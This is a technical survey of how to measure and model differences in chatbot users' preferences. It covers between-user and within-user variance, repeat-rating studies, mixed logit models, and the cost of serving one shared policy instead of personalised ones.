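People agreed no more about the objects than about the random patterns. The repeated ratings show that they had stable tastes in objects and almost none in patterns, and the estimated interaction was sizeable only where the ratings were repeatable. The estimated rater effect was large for the patterns, meaning that some people were more lenient than others even when they had no consistent view of which pattern was more beautiful. The second block came straight after the first, so memory may have raised the correlations for faces and objects.

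The psychologists then simulated 356,400 datasets, with 20 to 100 raters and 10 to 60 images, to see how many people and images such a study needs. Estimates were reasonably precise with about 60 raters and 30 images. Using too few images was a particular problem. With only ten images, 100 raters gave no more precise an estimate of people's consistency than 20 raters did with 20 images. Above ten images, adding raters improved the estimate of the interaction, the part that matters for personalisation, more than adding images did.

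In a third study, 44 students rated either 66 faces or 66 objects ten times each. For faces, shared taste accounted for about half of the combined variance from shared taste and interaction when the researchers used all ten rounds. When they used only two, the estimate ranged from 39 to 62 per cent depending on which two they chose, enough to change whether shared or personal taste appeared to matter more. The estimates settled after about six rounds, and the researchers recommend using more than two wherever participants can tolerate it.

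They also warn against averaging a person's repeated judgements before fitting the model if the total should include noise. Averaging two judgements halves the within-user variance. In population B, it would fall from 0.09 to 0.045, and the between-user share would appear to be 78 per cent instead of 64.

The guidelines of 60 users and 30 comparisons come from numerical ratings. A choice between two responses carries less information than a score on a scale, so these numbers are better read as minimums for preference data. The results also depend on the question asked. People could not agree on which objects were beautiful, but there was very high agreement about which of the same objects looked dangerous.

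### Tastes that vary within a person

Crossed effects measure how much users differ but do not explain why. Mixed logit models, a type of feature-based choice model used in economics, link those differences to particular features. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) applies this approach to chatbot responses, estimating how tastes for features such as length and emoji vary between users.

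Most applications assume that each person's weights stay fixed from one choice to the next. Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, set out a version that drops this assumption. Each user's average weights come from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Ω_B. On each occasion, the weights that the user actually applies come from a second normal distribution, centred on the user's average, with covariance matrix Ω_W. If d is the difference in features between two responses, the variance of the noisy reward difference is

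dᵀΩ_B d + dᵀΩ_W d + π²/3.

The between-user share is the between-user variance divided by the total variance. Suppose the responses differ in one feature, whose weight has a variance of 2 between users and 1 within them. The share is 2/(2 + 1 + 3.29), or 32 per cent, if the responses differ by one unit, and 18/(18 + 9 + 3.29), or 59 per cent, if they differ by three. The share cannot exceed two-thirds, however large the difference, because a third of the variance in the weight is within users.

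Recovering both matrices from data is hard. Hess and Train (2011), in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, simulated 31 forms of variation in taste and ran more than 16,000 estimations. When tastes varied only between people, every method captured the variation if the sample was large enough. When tastes also varied between one person's choices, the methods had more trouble distinguishing the two kinds of variation. Only the method that needed the most computing recovered both adequately, and it took a very long time to run. Hess and Train concluded that these models may need more data than researchers commonly assume, and that differences in taste are especially hard to recover when each person makes only one choice.

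Newer methods take less computing time. Becker, Danaf and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Estimator for Logit Mixtures with Inter- and Intra-Consumer Heterogeneity*, simulated 500 people making eight choices each, with a true within-person standard deviation of 0.50 for one taste. Their Bayesian method gave an estimate of 0.49 in 134 minutes, while the older method, maximum simulated likelihood, gave 0.42 in 2,246 minutes. With 2,000 people, both estimates were within 2 per cent of the true value. Krueger and colleagues simulated 250 or 1,000 people making 8 or 16 choices each. They found that a faster approximate method usually recovered the within-person matrix better than either the Bayesian method or maximum simulated likelihood, especially with 250 people.

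If a model leaves out the within-person part, the noise term may not absorb it, and estimates of the between-user variance can be too high or too low. Becker and colleagues simulated choices between cars in which two tastes had a within-person standard deviation twice the between-person one. A model with only between-person variation underestimated the average weight on a car's size by 10 per cent, and the spread of that weight between people by about as much. It overestimated the spread of the weight on electric power by 13 per cent. Adding the within-person part corrected most of these errors, though the covariance between two other tastes remained about 40 per cent too low.

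In a mixed logit model, within-person variation means variation from one choice to the next. The choices usually involve different options, so Ω_W can include stable taste. For example, a user may always want short answers to factual questions and long ones to requests for advice. If the model has no term for the kind of prompt, this user's weight on length appears to change from occasion to occasion. A personalised model could learn this pattern, so counting it as inconsistency understates what personalisation can do. Exact repeats avoid the problem because the prompt is the same both times.

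### Three sources of confusion

A large difference in rewards may reflect strong preferences or low noise, and the Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish the two. Hess and Train (2017) show why in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*. Write the utility of an option as α · x + ε/σ, where x lists its features, α is the person's weights and a larger σ means less noise. Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying everything by σ gives (σα) · x + ε without changing any choice. We can therefore estimate only the product σα from choices, and doubling a person's weights has the same effect on their choices as halving their noise.

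*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling the noise is the same as halving every reward difference, and that it turns a 90 per cent chance of picking the better option into 75 per cent. Repeated judgements can't distinguish more noise from smaller reward differences, since both imply the same p_u. Models with a parameter for each person's noise level can't either. Hess and Train show that this parameter picks up any correlation between tastes, whatever its cause.

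Rewards may therefore vary widely between users only because some users are more careful than others. The ratios between one user's weights are unaffected, because σ cancels. To estimate how much a user loses by getting the wrong response, however, a developer needs to know how strong the user's preferences are, which choices alone do not show.

Differences in prompts can also make users with the same tastes look different. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the Bradley-Terry model can place a fixed set of items on one scale only if chains of comparisons connect them all, whereas in preference training each item is usually a unique pair of prompt and response. Users who write their own prompts may have no comparisons in common. Suppose Ana and Ben both pick the longer response 80 per cent of the time when asking for an explanation and 20 per cent of the time when asking for a fact. If 90 per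 cent of Ana's prompts ask for explanations and 90 per cent of Ben's ask for facts, Ana picks the longer response 74 per cent of the time and Ben 26 per cent. Pooling over prompts gives a between-user variance of 0.24², or 0.058, and a between-user share of 23 per cent, although the true share is zero.

Small samples cause a different problem, because an estimated variance can fall to zero when the true one is positive. In the study of short stories, 6 of the 18 fits put the variance between pairs at exactly zero, probably because seven annotators and 20 pairs were too few to detect the differences. An estimate can also be positive when the true variance is zero. When Becker and colleagues simulated people with no within-person variation, their fuller model still estimated a standard deviation of 0.16 for one taste, which was statistically significant by the usual test. The agreement formula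 can also give a negative share, when a happens to fall below b. A developer who replaces negative results with zero before averaging over comparisons will overestimate the between-user variance.

### A measurement protocol

1. Choose at least 30 comparisons between responses that the developer might really serve, and show all of them to at least 60 users. If users must also judge prompts of their own, analyse those separately.
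2. Show each user the same comparisons again after several days, with the earlier choices hidden and the left and right positions swapped. The swap makes a habit of choosing one side count as inconsistency instead of taste. Add a third round if the budget allows. Time may be the main limit: the annotators of short stories took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, so 30 such pairs judged three times would take each user nearly eight hours.
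3. Remove careless users with separate attention checks. Removing people because they contradicted themselves would raise a and hide the within-user variance.
4. Calculate a and b for each comparison, average each over the comparisons, and apply the formulas. Keep negative values.
5. Estimate the margin of error by resampling whole users and repeating the calculation. In the study of short stories, resampling only the pairs made 10 of the 18 results look clearly different from an even split, while resampling annotators left 5.
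6. Fit a crossed model with an interaction to the same data as a check, and state whether its share is on the logistic scale.
7. For each comparison, estimate how many users lean towards each response, since the between-user share alone cannot tell populations like C and D apart.

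## How large the two parts are in measured preferences

No published study of chatbot responses appears to follow such a protocol in full. Some researchers have asked several people to judge the same responses, but only once. Others have asked people to judge the same responses twice, but had only one person judge each response. The complete splits of the variance come from psychology, where several people have rated the same pictures, such as faces and paintings, more than once.

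### Seven readers of short stories

For overall preference, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the study of stories by reasoning and non-reasoning models, gives these estimates:

| Match-up | Pair variance | Annotator variance | Annotator share for a given pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 6% |
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning) and GPT-4o | 0 | 0.49 | 13% |
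| GPT-5 (high reasoning) and GPT-4o | 0 | 0.58 | 15% |

The last column shows the annotator variance as a share of the sum of that variance and 3.29, the noise variance on the logistic scale. Over all 18 fits this share runs from 1 to 24 per cent, with a median of about 10. The annotator variance was larger than the pair variance in 12 fits, ten of which involved GPT-5. When readers compared DeepSeek's two models, which share a base model, the pair variance was larger for four of the six questions.

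GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, so a taste for short sentences could explain why some readers tended to prefer one model. The annotator variance includes only general preferences like this, so the full between-user share is probably higher than the table's figure, but nobody knows by how much.

Despite the zeros in the table, the pairs may have differed in how well matched they were. In three of the 60 pairs, all seven readers preferred the same story, which the researchers take as a sign that readers agree when one story is clearly better. This is weak evidence, because seven readers choosing at random would all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 64, so about one pair in 60 would be unanimous by chance.

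Any two readers preferred the same story 51.9 per cent of the time, which makes the total variance 0.24, just below its maximum of 0.25. As further evidence that the disagreement reflects taste, the researchers point out that each reader's answers were consistent with one another. For six of the seven readers, at least one of the five specific questions, such as which story was more engaging, matched the overall preference with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. This makes random clicking unlikely. But each reader answered all six questions about a pair of stories together, so a passing impression could have influenced every answer, and the reader might not make the same choice a week later.

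### What large datasets reveal about individual users

Seven students are too few to represent the public. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, and all were instructed to rank responses solely by their own opinions and preferences.

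Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for the response features on which these annotators differ most. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes the difference between two responses using a few features from a longer list, and had a language model put each feature into words. They then gave each annotator a separate weight for each feature, controlling for length.

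Annotators differed most over formatting. On average they strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but the weight on this feature varied between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.42, and the model estimates that 18 per cent of them prefer paragraphs. The next most divisive feature, with a standard deviation of 0.22, was whether a request for drafted text was answered with prose or with an outline or template.

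These figures give a rough between-user share. If two responses differ by one standard deviation on the formatting feature, the between-user variance in log-odds is 0.42² = 0.18, and the share is 0.18/(0.18 + 3.29), or 5 per cent. If they differ by three, the variance is nine times as large and the share is 33 per cent. Most pairs do not differ on a given feature, so those that do can easily be three standard deviations apart. For the next most divisive feature, the shares are 1 and 12 per cent.

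Even a real, stable taste of this kind can help little with prediction overall. Movva and colleagues fitted the formatting weight to 16 conversations from each annotator and left every other taste at its average. This improved predictions of each annotator's other choices by about 1 per cent, as measured by AUC, a standard score for how well a model ranks likely outcomes above unlikely ones. Their estimates also do not cover any taste that the features do not describe.

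PRISM, the other large dataset with rater identities, can't be used to measure disagreement directly because no two participants judged the same responses. It also captures different preferences. Its responses come from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, the researchers had one model write four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in topic, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget travel. If every response to a question about abortion engages with it, the data can't show who would have preferred a refusal.

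Some studies of personalisation use judges who are not the users. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, took real people's chatbot histories and asked three paid annotators to judge responses written for those people. Agreement was modest at every stage:

| What the annotators judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether a statement about the user was justified by the user's conversations | 0.314 |
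| Whether a fact about the user should affect the response | 0.426 |
| Whether the personalised response was better than a generic one | 0.310 (weighted) |

The weighted version of kappa counts a near miss on the five-point scale as partial agreement. These figures probably overstate how far people in general would agree. For the second task, the researchers tried out seven annotators, removed two whose answers were far from the others', and kept three whose pairwise kappas were between about 0.4 and 0.6. The same three then compared the responses. Because they were judging for somebody else, their disagreements reflect both different tastes and different guesses about what that person would want. Zhang, Liu and August conclude that the person being served should ideally be the judge.

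### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a three-day repeat test in which participants chose between a response that used their personal information and one that did not. Each participant judged responses to their own questions, so the study has no agreement rate between users and cannot separate between-user variance from within-user variance.

Participants repeated their original preference in 68.0 per cent of cases overall, but they may have been more consistent when that preference was strong. When they had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 per cent), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6 per cent) when they had called it "slightly better". The corresponding within-user variances are 0.13 and 0.21. With so few comparisons, this gap could be due to chance. The researchers had also chosen pairs that differed substantially,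 so people might be less consistent about ordinary pairs.

PRISM contains some accidental repeats, where a person typed the same thing twice and got the same reply. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person scored, on a scale of about 100 points. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20 per cent), yet the median annotator was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if people with many such pairs were more consistent than people with few, so neither describes everybody. Because these are scores rather than choices, the differences also include shifts in how leniently a person scored.

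### Complete splits for paintings and faces

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces from 1 to 7, and then to rate them all again a week later. About half of the women rated by their own taste, with these results:

| Part of the variance | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
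| Quality (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Interaction (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Leniency | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise, including shifts between sessions | 24.4% | 19.7% |

Excluding leniency and noise, private taste accounts for 74 per cent of the variation in taste in paintings and 36 per cent in faces. The participants were mostly psychology students in Vienna. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose pictures that varied widely in appeal, which raises the shared part and may be one reason they found more shared taste in faces than the Princeton psychologists did.

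To compare these ratings with choices between responses, suppose that people shown two random pictures choose the one they would score higher at that moment, and that all parts of the score follow normal distributions. Two people's score gaps then have a correlation of

ρ = quality/(quality + interaction + noise),

since leniency cancels. For one person on two occasions, the interaction is the same both times, so the correlation is

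ρ = (quality + interaction)/(quality + interaction + noise).

Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. For paintings, the variances are 0.460 for quality, 1.342 for the interaction and 0.653 for noise, leaving out the tiny session effects. These variances give correlations of 0.19 between people and 0.73 within a person, and so agreement rates of 56 and 76 per cent. The between-user share is (0.76 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 46 per cent.

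| What people compared | Two people agree | One person repeats their choice | Between-user share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories by language models | 52% | Not measured | Unknown |
| Responses with and without personal information | Not measured | 68% | Unknown |
| Abstract paintings | 56% | 76% | 46% |
| Faces | 67% | 79% | 37% |

Each person was about as consistent in judging paintings as in judging faces, but people agreed with one another much less about paintings. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed 56.0 per cent of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, the same rate as for the paintings. That study reports no repeated judgments, so we can't tell whether people are as consistent about persuasiveness as they are about paintings.

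Agreement also depends on how close the items are in quality. In an earlier study that the story researchers cite, five raters scored 97 stories, some by people and some by much weaker language models. The reliability of a single rater (the share of variance that reflects differences between the stories) was 0.24. For pairs of stories by recent models, it was 0.08. The earlier raters used a five-point scale instead of a forced choice, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a drop when neither story is bad. As models improve, differences in quality that people agree on may explain less of their choices, and taste and indifference may explain more.

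The other half of the women in Vienna had to guess what people in general would like. Guessing reduced the variance from private taste and increased the unexplained variance for both paintings and faces. For paintings, private taste fell from 46.5 to 38.2 per cent of the total variance, and the unexplained part rose from 22.6 to 31.1 per cent. If raters of chatbot responses behave the same way, data from contractors who guess what customers want will understate how much users differ and overstate how inconsistent they are.

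### How much one person's ratings vary

A person's consistency can vary. In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023), 50 people rated the beauty of 75 varied photographs from 1 to 7, then rated them again. The differences between a person's two ratings of a photograph had a standard deviation of 0.91. If the two ratings are independent and equally noisy, each has a standard deviation of 0.91/√2, or 0.64 points.

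The standard deviation of the differences was 1.31 when all 75 photographs showed sunsets and 0.90 in a matching experiment with varied photographs, so the within-user variance was about twice as large for the sunsets. Changing the order of the sunsets did not affect the standard deviation. But with 75 pictures of one model in one outfit, a new order raised it from 1.13 to 1.20, because people's ratings depended partly on the picture they had just seen.

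Ratings also varied more when people had more photographs to rate. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.24 with one photograph and 0.64 with nine. To estimate how much memory contributed to this, Pombo and colleagues gave every photograph a name and later asked people to rate it from the name alone. They assumed that a second rating combines memory with a fresh impression, each weighted by its reliability. Removing the estimated effect of memory raised the standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.52 for one photograph, but only from 0.91 to 1.00 for 75. Memory therefore makes ratings more consistent mainly when there are few items to remember. Even without memory, ratings varied more when there were more photographs, though this may be partly because people with more photographs also waited longer between ratings.

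### What within-user variance contains

Inattention is the simplest source of within-user variance. In PRISM, a chatbot repeated a user's message back, and the user scored that reply 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 44 exact repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and attributes four of them to careless or confused rating. It classes 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real view to report. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified the cases by their own reading. They chose the 44 for being inconsistent, so the counts do not show how common inconsistency is.

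Removing inconsistent raters to deal with inattention can also change whose opinions count. The same paper tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so the filter made the verdicts stricter. Some of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. PluriHarms also has no exact repeats, so the researchers compared ratings of similar prompts, and an annotator who saw a real difference between two prompts could look inconsistent. The paper leaves open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

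Near-ties are another source of within-user variance. When two responses are about equally good, even a careful person may choose differently next time. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) asked people to compare research ideas and allowed ties. Two people gave the same answer 44.0 per cent of the time and opposite answers 10 per cent of the time. In the other 46 per cent of cases, one person had a preference and the other called it a tie. If the study had forced everyone to choose, and people had broken ties at random, half of those cases would have become disagreements, raising the rate of opposite answers to at least 33 per cent without any change in people's tastes. Near-ties add a lot of within-user variance, but users lose little from them because either response would do.

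Choices also depend on the situation. A person may want a short answer while travelling and a detailed one at a desk. To separate this from noise, apply the law of total variance once more, this time to one user's judgements of a single comparison. If p_uc is user u's choice probability in situation c, then

p_u(1 − p_u) = Var_c(p_uc) + E_c[p_uc(1 − p_uc)].

Suppose a user prefers the shorter response 90 per cent of the time on a phone and 10 per cent at a desk, and is in each situation equally often. Overall p_u is 0.5 and the within-user variance is 0.25, the same as for someone with no preference. But the situation accounts for 0.16 of that variance, leaving 0.09 as noise. A model given the user's device can pick the preferred response 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without that information.

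A model should not adapt to every predictable change in a person's ratings. In PluriHarms, one annotator scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harm and a reworded version of the same request at 0. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7 per cent of ratings differed by more than 30 points. A model could learn which wordings people find less alarming, but a developer would not want the wording to change how it treats the same dangerous request. Other cases are less clear. One person scored a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A model can adapt to such a shift only if something in the conversation indicates what the person wants at the time.

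Finally, people's tastes change over time. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions correlated only weakly between surveys. He took this as evidence that many had no stable opinion, though a change of mind would also lower the correlation. Telling the two explanations apart takes at least three rounds of judgements. After a lasting change, later answers agree with each other but not with the first, while noise affects all rounds alike. A model that gives more weight to recent judgements can follow a lasting change. For chatbot responses, however, the longest gap in the repeat tests described here is three days, and there seems to be no published study of how much users' preferences change over months.

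## What one model for everybody loses when users differ

The cost of giving everybody the same model depends on what the model is for. The simplest use is predicting judgements. Suppose a model predicts, for one comparison, a probability q that the user will prefer the first response, and let Z again be 1 if the user does and 0 if not. User u's judgements vary around p_u with variance p_u(1 − p_u), so the average squared error for that user is

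E[(Z − q)²|u] = p_u(1 − p_u) + (p_u − q)².

Averaging over users splits the second term in two:

E[(Z − q)²] = E_u[p_u(1 − p_u)] + Var_u(p_u) + (p̄ − q)².

A shared model minimizes expected squared error by predicting q = p̄, which removes the last term. A model conditioned on the user can predict p_u, which also removes the between-user variance. The extra loss from using one prediction for all users is therefore Var_u(p_u). The within-user variance remains even if the model predicts every p_u exactly. In population B, where half the users have a choice probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the shared model's error is 0.25 and the user-conditioned model's is 0.09.

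Reward models usually train on log loss, for which the extra loss is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between p_u and p̄. When users differ only moderately, this is about Var_u(p_u)/(2p̄(1 − p̄)), or half the between-user share. For population B the approximation gives 0.32 and the exact figure is 0.37.

### Choosing one of two responses

A chatbot has to give an answer, and a better prediction is useful only if it changes which answer the user gets. In the choice game that Barreto and colleagues describe, the best user-agnostic policy satisfies users at a rate of max(p̄, 1 − p̄), and the best user-aware policy at a rate of E_u[max(p_u, 1 − p_u)]. Since max(p, 1 − p) equals 1/2 + |p − 1/2|, the difference between the two rates is

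personalisation gain = E_u|p_u − 1/2| − |E_u[p_u] − 1/2|.

Zhang and colleagues give this formula as a theorem and use convexity to prove that the gain is never negative. The function |p − 1/2| is convex because its graph is a V, and a straight line between any two points on that graph never passes below it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average, so E_u|p_u − 1/2| ≥ |E_u[p_u] − 1/2|.

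Suppose p̄ is at least 1/2, so that the user-agnostic policy gives everybody the first response. The gain is then the average over users of |p_u − 1/2| − (p_u − 1/2). This difference is zero for users who lean towards the first response and 1 − 2p_u for users who lean towards the second, because their chance of getting the response they prefer rises from p_u to 1 − p_u.

| Population | p_u in each half | Between-user share | Best user-agnostic policy | Best user-aware policy | Gain | Standard deviation of p_u |
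|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 64% | 50% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.0 and 0.5 | 33% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.9 and 0.3 | 37.5% | 60% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

C gains nothing because none of its users are below one half, so knowing the user would improve predictions but never change the answer.

The gain cannot exceed the standard deviation of p_u. By the triangle inequality,

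|p_u − 1/2| ≤ |p_u − p̄| + |p̄ − 1/2|.

Averaging over users and subtracting |p̄ − 1/2| from both sides shows that the gain is at most E_u|p_u − p̄|. The average size of a quantity is never more than the square root of its average square, so

gain ≤ E_u|p_u − p̄| ≤ √Var_u(p_u).

Population B reaches this limit. When the pooled percentage is far from 50, a tighter limit is available. The average square of p_u − 1/2 is Var_u(p_u) + (p̄ − 1/2)², so the gain is at most

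√(Var_u(p_u) + (p̄ − 1/2)²) − |p̄ − 1/2|.

For D this gives 0.22, close to the true gain of 0.2.

Between-user variance therefore rules out a large gain only when it is very small. If half the users have a choice probability of 0.6 and half have 0.4, the between-user variance is 0.01 and the share is only 4 per cent, yet personalisation raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. A large variance does not guarantee any gain, as C shows.

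Zhang and colleagues write that the gain is typically positive when preferences differ and "increases with the degree of preference disagreement". If disagreement means between-user variance, this isn't always true. Population C has 25 times the variance of a population split between 0.55 and 0.45, but C gains nothing and the other population gains 5 points. The claim can also fail when two populations have the same pooled percentage. If 20 per cent of users always choose the first response and 80 per cent are undecided, the pooled figure is 60 per cent, the variance is 0.04 and the gain is zero. If half the users are at 0.75 and half at 0.45, the pooled figure is still 60 per cent and the variance is only 0.0225, but the gain is 5 points.

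The claim does hold in a narrower sense. If users move further apart through movements away from the average that balance each other, convexity ensures that the gain never falls. For two equal-sized groups, the gain is the standard deviation minus |p̄ − 1/2|, or zero if that is negative. Moving the groups apart leaves the gain at zero until one of them crosses 1/2, after which the gain rises by one point for each extra point of standard deviation.

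The Vienna ratings of paintings and faces give a rough idea of how much accuracy a policy loses by ignoring individual taste. Under the same normal model that produced their agreement rates, a policy that always picks the picture with the higher general quality matches a person's choice with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between two people's score gaps. The same formula applies to a policy that also knows the person's stable taste, but ρ is then the correlation between one person's score gaps on two occasions. Knowing that taste raises the success rate from 64 to 83 per cent for paintings and from 75 to 85 per cent for faces, on which people agree more. The higher figure in each pair assumes perfect knowledge of each person's taste, so it is an upper limit. Nobody has the equivalent figures for chatbot responses.

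### A policy held near a reference model

Success rates count every satisfied user equally, however much the user cares. Language models also train under a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and seldom give one response with certainty. To include both, let r_u(y) be user u's reward for response y. The value of a policy π to that user is

V_u(π) = E_{y~π}[r_u(y)] − β KL(π || π_ref).

The best policy for user u is the reweighted reference model from earlier, π_u(y) = π_ref(y)e^(r_u(y)/β)/Z_u, where Z_u makes the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026) derives this solution by setting the derivative for each response to zero, and notes that it is unique because the penalised objective is strictly concave. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

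r_u(y) = β log[π_u(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z_u.

Put this into V_u(π) and write the penalty as the average of β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The reference model cancels, leaving

V_u(π) = β log Z_u − β KL(π || π_u).

The divergence is zero when π is the user's own optimal policy, π_u, so a user who gets some other policy π loses exactly β KL(π || π_u).

Averaging V_u over users replaces r_u with the mean reward r̄(y) = E_u[r_u(y)]. As Shirali and colleagues show, the best single policy is therefore π̄(y), proportional to π_ref(y)e^(r̄(y)/β). Its average loss, which can be called the sharing loss, is

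sharing loss = β E_u KL(π̄ || π_u).

An approximation connects this to the variance split. Let δ_u(y) = r_u(y) − r̄(y), the amount by which user u's reward departs from the mean. Dividing the formula for π_u by the one for π̄ shows that π_u(y) is proportional to π̄(y)e^(δ_u(y)/β), so

KL(π̄ || π_u) = log E_{y~π̄}[e^(δ_u(y)/β)] − E_{y~π̄}[δ_u(y)/β].

When x is small, log E[e^x] is about E[x] + Var(x)/2. The divergence is then about Var_y(δ_u)/(2β²), and

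sharing loss ≈ (1/(2β)) E_u Var_y(r_u(y) − r̄(y)),

where y comes from the single policy π̄. Leniency drops out, because raising all of a user's rewards by the same amount does not change their variance over responses. It drops out of the exact loss too, since it leaves π_u unchanged. What remains is the user-by-response interaction, weighted by how often the single policy gives each response.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses. Half the users assign the first response a reward 1 higher than the second, and the other half assign it a reward 1 lower. The mean difference is zero, so the best single policy gives each response half the time. Each user's rewards are 1/2 above the mean for one response and 1/2 below it for the other, so the variance is 1/4 and the approximate loss is 1/(8β).

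| β | How often a user's own optimal policy gives the preferred response | Exact sharing loss | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.217 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.431 | 1.250 |

The approximation works when reward differences are small compared with β, and fails badly at β = 0.1. The exact loss can't exceed 0.5 here, because a user gets the wrong response half the time and each wrong response reduces the reward by 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the same example without a penalty. Every fixed policy has an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that can distinguish the two types of user has a utility of 1.

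As β approaches zero, the sharing loss approaches the average reward when each user gets their favourite response minus the average reward when everyone gets the best single response. For two responses with reward difference d_u, this equals ½(E_u|d_u| − |E_u[d_u]|). This has the same form as the gain formula, with reward differences in place of choice probabilities, so it is again zero unless some users prefer one response and some prefer the other.

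With a stronger penalty, users who all prefer the same response can still lose a little by sharing a policy. Suppose the reward difference between the two responses is 1 for half the users and 3 for the other half. At β = 1, the two groups' own optimal policies would give the preferred response 73 and 95 per cent of the time, respectively, and the shared policy gives it 88 per cent of the time. The sharing loss is 0.054. At β = 0.1, all three policies almost always give the preferred response, and the loss is about two millionths.

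### Why pooled training can miss the best single policy

So far the single policy has been the best one available. DPO on pooled judgements may not find it. If a developer deploys some other single policy π, the algebra above, with r̄ in place of r_u, shows that π falls short of π̄ by β KL(π || π̄). This shortfall can be called the targeting loss, because it comes from training towards the wrong target. The average loss from any single policy is then

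β E_u KL(π || π_u) = sharing loss + β KL(π || π̄).

Only personalisation can recover the sharing loss. A better way of training one model could remove the targeting loss without personalising anything.

Suppose 60 per cent of users have a reward difference of +2 between two responses and 40 per cent have a difference of −4. The mean difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so the best single policy favours the second response. But users choose the first response in 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536 of comparisons, so DPO fits a reward difference of log(0.536/0.464) = 0.14 and favours the first.

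With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, DPO's policy gives the first response 81 per cent of the time, while the best single policy gives it 2 per cent of the time. The sharing loss is 1.20 and the targeting loss is 0.28. The variance approximation gives only 0.76 for the sharing loss, so the approximation can be too low as well as too high.

DPO goes wrong here because choices understate strong preferences. A user with a reward difference of 2 picks the preferred response 88 per cent of the time, and one with a difference of 4 picks it 98 per cent of the time. Doubling the strength of the preference adds only 10 points. Shirali and colleagues express this with a Taylor expansion around the mean difference d̄:

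E_u[sigmoid(d_u)] ≈ sigmoid(d̄) + ½ sigmoid″(d̄) Var_u(d_u).

Pooled training treats the left side as sigmoid(d̄), so it ignores the term that contains the between-user variance. In the example, sigmoid(−0.4) is 0.40 and the extra term adds 0.20, which gives a predicted win rate of 61 per cent for the first response. The true rate is 54 per cent. The correction moves the prediction in the right direction but overshoots, as expected with a variance as large as 8.64.

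### The Borda count

When there are more than two responses, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled judgements ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and comparisons chosen uniformly at random.

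The reason lies in the condition for the best fit. Setting the derivative of the log loss with respect to the reward of response y to zero gives

Σ_{y′} sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ_{y′} P(y preferred to y′).

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y, and the right side is the number y actually gets. The predicted number rises with r(y), so the response with more wins must get the higher reward. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO and to datasets in which some responses appear more often than others, where the Borda count weights each opponent by how often it appears.

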